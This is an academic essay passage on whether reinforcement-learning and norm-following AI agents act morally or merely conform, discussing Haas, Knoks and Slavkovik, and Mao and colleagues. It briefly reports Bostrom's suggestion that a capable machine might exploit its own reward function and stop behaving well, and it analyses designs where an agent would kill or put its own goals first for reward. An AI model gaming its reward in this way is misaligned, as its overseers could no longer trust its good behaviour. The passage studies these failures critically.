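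3. **Learning what pays.** The waitress says goodbye cheerfully or angrily. Her reaction raises or lowers the value of leaving that tip after that quality of service.

At first the visitor plans, using a model of how the restaurant works. After enough meals, the visitor relies on stored values instead, and the setting prompts the right tip. Colombo draws the testable prediction that people can comply with a norm out of habit, without thinking about what anyone expects of them. On Bicchieri's account, by contrast, a preference for obeying a social norm depends on such expectations.

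The inferred situation corresponds to a BDI agent's beliefs, the learned values correspond roughly to its desires, and searching the model resembles planning. Nothing corresponds to an intention, which would keep the visitor committed to a plan. More importantly, the visitor has no normative belief. He learns that a 15% tip gets a smile, but he never needs to learn that customers ought to tip. If waitresses stopped reacting to tips, he would eventually stop tipping, like the Q-learner whose fines ended.

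Colombo's proposal therefore explains compliance better than it explains internalisation or moral judgment. Colombo presents it as a hypothesis about the brain and accepts that people who learn this way could pick up immoral norms as easily as good ones.

### Which architectures researchers have compared with people

Among the learning models, those of Maier and colleagues and Tahmasebi and colleagues have the best human data, but the data are mostly about what people would do themselves, with little about how they judge the actions of others, which a judging agent has to get right. The workshop paper *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture* (2023) proposes a learner of this kind to make AI systems safer, and reports that the learner captured how people learned in a large online experiment. Wilson and Scheutz's model predicts judgments but does not learn.

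Researchers have compared BDI agents with people less often, and mainly on behaviour. Beheshti and colleagues tested CSL against surveys of students' smoking. The norm-salience models related to EMIL-I-A reproduced how people contributed or cooperated in laboratory games. The papers on BOID, n-BDI and the Robin Hood program demonstrate them on invented cases or in simulations and report no comparison with people's moral judgments.

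A programmer could set up such a comparison without much difficulty by giving Cointe and colleagues' procedure the six trolley scenarios that Wilson and Scheutz used. A single agent could not match people's responses to at least one scenario, in which 48% called the action permissible, because the procedure can answer only yes or no. But a population of agents that ranked their ethical principles differently could divide as people did. Researchers could then estimate each participant's ranking from their answers to some dilemmas and check whether it predicts their answers to others.

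## Whether these agents act morally or only conform

An agent could match people's answers to every trolley problem without responding to anything that makes pushing the man wrong. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. UAB, a co-author's university, gives the example of an AI model that decides who receives an organ transplant. A model that had only learned to match the right answers in past cases might fail with a new kind of patient.

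### The case for learned moral competence

Haas is more optimistic than most philosophers about what reinforcement learners could become. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Human moral cognition rests on learned valuation.
2. Artificial learners can value things in the same way.
3. Artificial learners can therefore acquire moral competence.

Haas (2023) defines valuation in *The Evaluative Mind* as an automatic process that assigns reward and value to whatever a person perceives, feels or might do. As in Q-learning, value is how much reward something is likely to lead to, so grinding coffee beans has value only because it leads to coffee.

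There is good evidence that brains do this. In the 1990s, researchers found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely fits temporal-difference learning, the family of algorithms that includes Q-learning. Valuation even affects what people see. When each eye is shown a different picture, people see the two alternately, and a picture associated with a reward tends to dominate. Parkinson's disease damages the reward system, and most studies find that patients have trouble remembering to do things they had planned. Haas concludes that valuation occurs throughout the mind, but doesn't claim that it guides every mental process, since a single counterexample would refute that.

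There is less evidence that morality depends on valuation. Haas points out that people with psychopathic traits do badly at a gambling task that requires learning from losses, which suggests a problem with valuation as well as with empathy. But the two problems could occur together without one causing the other. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI*, an article about a talk by Haas, says that people can attach value to abstract things such as justice, but it presents the link between valuation and morality as an assumption. Even if every moral judgment involves valuation, something else has to make it moral, because a person can value something negatively without judging it morally, like Ayars's Sam, who dreads cafés without disapproving of them.

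That extra ingredient might be innate. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* discusses the theory that children are born with a "universal moral grammar", which lets them learn the morality of their culture quickly, much as an innate grammar might help them learn a language. If so, a machine without this grammar might not learn the same morality as a child, even from the same experiences. A designer could perhaps build the grammar in, but the machine's competence would then come only partly from learning.

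The second premise is also uncertain, because nobody knows where human rewards come from. A designer gives an artificial learner its reward, but a brain has to turn the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace into a reward by itself. Haas takes no position on how the brain does this. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes the question as hard because whatever serves as reward in people has to be simple enough to be an innate signal, yet also worth pursuing for its own sake. Still, people do not choose their innate rewards either, so the fact that a designer chose a machine's reward does not by itself rule out competence.

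Haas illustrates the argument with a *gridworld*, a simple simulated environment, in which an agent learns to trade off monetary profit against fair dealing. The benchmark is how people play the ultimatum game. Suppose the agent has ten coins to divide. Other players always accept five, but accept two only 20% of the time. A learner rewarded only with money values the fair offer at 5 and the greedy one at 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so it learns to make the fair one. If the others started to accept any offer, the greedy one would be worth 8 and the learner would switch to it. An agent that also counted an equal split as worth four coins in itself would value the fair offer at 5 + 4 = 9 and would keep making it. Therefore, unless the experimenters include situations in which unfair offers earn more, the gridworld can't show that an agent values fairness.

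Haas's proposal is theoretical. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* describes something similar, in which reinforcement learners learned about fairness by playing the ultimatum game with a model of human players. This is faster and cheaper than using real people, but the learners can only learn fairness as the model represents it.

In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, Haas claims only that if her account of the human mind is right, the same principles can help to design machines that pass a test in which people compare a machine's moral answers with a human's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults who did not know which answers came from a machine rated the moral reasoning of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, above that of people on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. Few philosophers would conclude that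 GPT-4 was more virtuous than those people. Because the test measures only performance, a further argument is needed to show that a machine that passes it is morally competent, and Haas accepts this in her later work on language models.

### The right action for the wrong reason

People care why someone does a good deed. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, cite research in which people thought worse of someone who volunteered at a charity for selfish reasons, such as impressing a date, than of someone who did not volunteer at all. A reinforcement learner invites a similar suspicion because it does everything for reward. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a sufficiently intelligent machine might exploit its own reward function. Such a machine would stop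 behaving well once it found an easier way to get the reward.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, try to make it clearer when a learner's behaviour counts as moral. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies the concepts common to all kinds of norms, whether moral, legal or prudential. It sorts these concepts into families. Knoks and Slavkovik's example is someone who can either buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders:

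| Family | Typical terms | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Deontic** | Right, wrong, required | Donating is right. |
| **Evaluative** | Good, bad, better | Donating is better than buying the ticket. |
| **Fittingness** | Justified, appropriate | Donating because people are dying is fitting. Donating because most doctors have brown eyes is not. |
| **Reason-related** | Reason for, reason against | The fact that people are dying is a reason to donate. |

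They then ask which parts of a learner these terms can describe. A reward can express how good an action is, or a reason for taking it, but it cannot express rightness, because rewards vary by degree and rightness does not. Rightness belongs to policies and to actions in particular states. The right policy is the one that earns the most reward overall, and an action is right if it is part of that policy, even if its own reward is negative.

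All this applies to any reward, including a selfish one. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that for the terms to be moral ones, the learner needs a separate reward function that represents morality. Even then, a single number can't represent each moral reason separately. If you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and pass a drowning child on the way, you should save the child. But the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which is why you owe your friend an apology. If a learner adds the two considerations together, the total doesn't show that the promise was a reason.

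Knoks and Slavkovik apply their criteria to three existing proposals:

- **Cake or Death.** In a 2016 paper by Abel and colleagues, an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and the agent can ask before it acts. The design has a separate moral reward, which Knoks and Slavkovik count in its favour. They object that the agent learns only one of the morally best policies, that its morality is incidental to maximising expected reward, and that the moral theory is very odd.
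- **Pac-Man.** Noothigattu and colleagues (2019) trained one policy to score points and another to imitate players who avoided eating ghosts, then had a third component switch between them. The rewards behind the second policy mixed game points with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.
- **Ranked values.** In work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2026), the learner has a separate reward for each of several values and satisfies the highest-ranked value first. Knoks and Slavkovik like this design best because it allows for different kinds of moral reason. But the ranking never changes with the situation, and one of the "ethical" values is the agent's own achievement. Achievement never comes first, but it can outrank other values, in which case the agent learns to put its own goal above some moral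 ones.

Some of the criticism of Cake or Death seems unfair. An agent needs only one good policy to act well, and since the only reward in the example is the moral one, maximising it is hardly incidental. A bigger problem is that the theory is odd. If the agent thinks killing and baking are equally likely to be ethical, a wrong choice has a reward of 0 and asking has no penalty, then asking first is worth 2, killing at once 1.5 and baking at once 0.5. An agent with nobody to ask would kill three people because the reward for killing, if it turns out to be ethical, is larger than the reward for baking.

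The same criteria help sort the designs in earlier sections. The reward of Tennant and colleagues' kind agent represents a moral principle, so moral terms apply to its policy. The first smart-grid learners averaged their judges' verdicts into one number, while the third version keeps a separate estimate for each value and so preserves the different ways an action can be good.

However, Knoks and Slavkovik's criteria do not settle whether an agent acts for the right reason. In the donation example, fittingness depends on why someone gives. For learners, Knoks and Slavkovik count an action as fitting if it belongs to the best policy, whatever the agent's reason. Suppose one coffee robot queues because people are waiting, and another queues because there is tape on the floor. In a café where the tape is always down when people are waiting, both follow the best policy and so count as responding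 fittingly.

An experimenter can tell these robots apart by removing the tape and leaving the people. This is the best reply to the objection because it shows that "for the right reason" can have a testable meaning for a machine. Testing is easier with a reason-based agent like Dargasz's, which stores its reasons explicitly. Other agents may need many tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises Haas and colleagues' roadmap, notes that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral. Even ten features that are each present or absent produce 1,024 combinations to check.

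### Raising the cost of helping

Mao and colleagues propose a different way to infer a motive. To test whether a volunteer is there to impress a date, the experimenter can assign the date to another shift or make the shifts longer, and see whether the volunteer still turns up. Even a sincere volunteer will give up at some point, but should put up with more inconvenience first. Psychologists use similar methods with animals, for example by making a rat press a lever more and more times for each reward until it stops.

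Mao and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of reinforcement learners that gather fruit in a simulated world. One agent is tall and can reach and digest any fruit. The other is short and can digest only yellow fruit. It cannot reach the trees, and its attempts to pick from shrubs succeed only 30% of the time. The tall agent cannot see which fruit is yellow, so the short one has to show it by trying to pick some. The researchers count an act of helping when the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks it and drops it, and the short agent eats it.

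The experimenters put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit to give the tall agent a reason not to help. The tall agent can eat either colour, so crossing the desert to help uses time it could spend eating. The agents trained with deserts up to 15 cells wide and were tested with deserts up to 20 cells wide. Nearly all the test widths were new to them.

The tall agent's reward at each step was

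reward = fruit eaten − β × max(own recent reward − partner's recent reward, 0)

"Recent reward" is a running total that shrinks by 2.5% per step, and β sets how heavily the agent is penalised for being ahead of its partner. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, A, B and C, with β values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert grew, A consistently helped more than B, and C stopped helping.

The test therefore ranked the agents in the order of the motives the experimenters had given them, which is a sensible first check on any measure of motive. But there was only one agent for each value of β, so part of the difference could be luck in training. Mao and colleagues draw no conclusion about the agents' morality, because A might be insensitive to cost in general. To rule this out, they would need to raise the cost of something morally neutral and show that A gives that up sooner. They did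 not run this comparison, and they doubt that the agents would pass it. They think the tall agents would probably not notice if the short one were gone.

Even with that comparison, the test could not rule out a strong selfish motive for helping. Someone desperate to impress a date might work very long shifts at the charity and still refuse to walk an extra mile to a cheaper supermarket. The experimenter also has to remove the selfish benefit, as in the original example of the volunteer.

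In the simulation, the payoff is part of the reward formula. A fruit that the partner eats narrows the gap by 1 at first, by 0.975 a step later, and so on, for a total of 40. If the tall agent stays ahead and later rewards are not discounted, one act of helping reduces Agent A's losses by 30 points (0.75 × 40) and Agent C's by 10. By the same arithmetic, each fruit that A eats while it is ahead gains it 1 point and eventually loses it 30. A could therefore reduce its losses by eating less, without helping its partner. Mao and colleagues report how often the agents helped but not how much they ate, so the results do not show whether A was trying to feed its partner or only to avoid being ahead.

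### An agent that internalises an unjust norm

Knoks and Slavkovik point out that researchers who build norm-following agents usually start from a set of norms that they stipulate to be moral. They can then easily tell whether an agent behaves morally, because they define moral behaviour as complying with those norms. Their experiments don't test whether the norms themselves are any good.

Suppose a robot waiter works in a café where everyone demands that staff serve people from a certain village last, however early they arrive. With the payoffs from the earlier example of fines, obeying this norm earns the waiter 3 per customer, while serving people in order of arrival earns 5 in goodwill and tips, minus a fine of 4. Once the fines end, a Q-learner will eventually learn to serve customers fairly, but an agent that has internalised the norm will go on discriminating indefinitely, because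 it counts each violation as a loss of 4 even without a fine.

Here the agent that merely conforms behaves better than the one that has internalised the norm. The discriminating waiter would also do well on a test of cost. If tips rose until fair service was worth 6, it would still refuse to serve fairly, because 6 − 4 is less than 3. Mao and colleagues' test can measure how committed an agent is, but the experimenter has to decide beforehand that the norm is morally good.

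None of the agents that learn norms from a group would detect the problem. EMIL-A and the newcomer agent in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's work infer which norms exist but do not evaluate what those norms require. Neumann's criticism that BOID cannot find a principle behind its obligations also applies to both agents.

One reply is that people often internalise unjust norms too. Many defenders of racial segregation sincerely believed in it, and we judge that they had terrible moral beliefs, not that they had none. This is a fair answer to the claim that the waiter cannot be acting from a moral motive, but it doesn't help someone who wants the waiter to behave well. It also leaves out that people can come to reject the norms they grew up with.

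A more useful reply is to give agents a way to evaluate norms. Levine and colleagues (2024) propose that people decide whether they may break a rule by imagining what the people affected would agree to if they could negotiate, which they call a "virtual bargain". The villagers would be unlikely to agree to be served last every day, but they might well agree to let someone about to faint go ahead of them. An agent that could simulate such negotiations would have grounds to reject the café's norm and keep the norm of queueing. But a designer would have to specify who takes part and what each participant wants, and if the designer left out the villagers, the agent would accept the café's norm.

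*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues, as Greene does, that sophisticated learning does not by itself make moral intuitions trustworthy. An artificial agent that gets better at learning from the café's customers will reproduce their prejudice more accurately.

### Rules against harm and mere customs

People do not treat all norms alike. From the 1970s on, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and others asked children about two kinds of rule. Most children said it would be wrong to hit someone even if the teacher allowed it, but fine to wear pyjamas to school if there were no rule against it. On this evidence, moral rules hold whatever an authority says, apply everywhere and concern harm or rights, while conventional rules depend on authority and differ from place to place.

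The mechanisms for learning norms make no such distinction. Köster and colleagues' agents learned to punish others for eating a harmless berry as well as a poisonous one. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, an agent incurs an internal penalty for breaking any norm it believes is in force, whether the norm forbids theft or moving while facing east. If the agent were convinced that neither rule was still in force, it would stop following both.

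This raises a problem for Andrighetto and colleagues' definition, in which a normative goal lasts only as long as the agent believes the norm exists. An agent with a normative goal of not hitting people would start hitting them if it learned that the norm had lapsed, so by Turiel's criterion it treats the ban on hitting as a convention. Tennant and colleagues' kind agent would meet that part of the criterion, because its reward for cooperating does not depend on what anyone else demands. But if a designer rewarded it in the same way for facing west, it would treat facing west as a moral rule too.

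A designer could represent harm to others as a permanent loss in the agent's reward, and customs as beliefs that the agent can revise. An agent that already values other people's welfare, like the learner in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, would not need the two kinds of rule stored separately. It could distinguish them by their effects on people, because hitting someone makes them worse off whatever the rules are, while wearing pyjamas to school does not.

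Critics doubt that people always judge harmful acts wrong whatever authorities permit, and harmless acts wrong only where a rule forbids them. In the early 1990s, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found that many people in Brazil and the United States, especially poorer ones, thought certain offensive but harmless acts were wrong everywhere, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. In 2007, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues found the opposite pattern for some harmful acts. For example, more people accepted an officer whipping a drunken sailor if it happened 300 years ago, when the practice was common and legal, than if it happened recently.

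McHugh and colleagues (2021) treat moral categorisation as a skill that people acquire through repetition and rehearsal while pursuing their goals, and that varies with context. If they are right, an artificial learner that treats some customs as moral rules is making a mistake that people also make, and with enough varied experience it might learn to distinguish the two as its community does.

This reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. Even Kelly and colleagues' participants distinguished between kinds of rule, although they did not draw the line where Turiel would have predicted. An agent with one internal penalty for all violations cannot make any such distinction, however much experience it has. To do so, it would need at least a way to represent why a rule matters.

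### Whether "belief" and "guilt" are more than labels

A programmer can name a variable "guilt", but renaming it "x17" would not change what the program does. In Beheshti and colleagues' study, a simulated park visitor has a "happiness" of 50, which rises when the visitor litters, but few people would say that the visitor is happy.

*Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) sets out a general version of this objection, which is that artificial entities are not moral agents because they have no internal mental states, and no amount of human-like behaviour can give them moral qualities. If this is correct, even an agent that passed all the tests above would only be conforming.

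Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, reject the premise. To them, a belief that one must queue is any state that arises from seeing and hearing about queues, combines with goals to produce queueing, and goes away when the evidence changes. It can consist of neurons or computer memory. EMIL-A's normative belief plays much of this role. The coffee robot's value of 1.2 for pushing in does not, because it cannot combine with new information about what the customers demand.

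Even under functionalism, it can be inaccurate to call a variable "guilt". Guilt leads people to confess, apologise and repair the damage, and they usually feel it more strongly if they meant to do harm. A variable that only subtracts 4 from the reward after a violation works like a fine. A designer could add the other functions of guilt, but critics will say that guilt also has to feel bad, and a description of what guilt does may never settle whether a machine feels anything.

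Some writers avoid the problem by setting a lower standard. Knoks and Slavkovik use a definition by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, on which a moral agent is anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil. They treat the definition as a stipulation and accept that it may include simple animals. They find it useful because people have an interest in machines that do more good than harm, whether or not those machines can be blamed. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* describes a system that learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral from data about typical human behaviour, and calls the result a form of moral competency. Because it learns from what people typically do, such a system trained in the café would probably classify serving the villagers last as right.

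Haas wants more than this. The philosopher John Haugeland remarked that computers don't "give a damn", and Haas replies that caring, in the basic sense, means assessing how things are going relative to one's goals. By that standard, Mao and colleagues' tall agent does care about something. But its reward formula represents its partner, the short agent, only as a number to compare with its own. If the designers replaced the short agent with a machine that turned fruit into points, the tall agent would have the same incentive to feed it. A functionalist can accept that this is not concern for another, because concern involves recognising that someone has needs, and the reward formula doesn't require the tall agent to do that.
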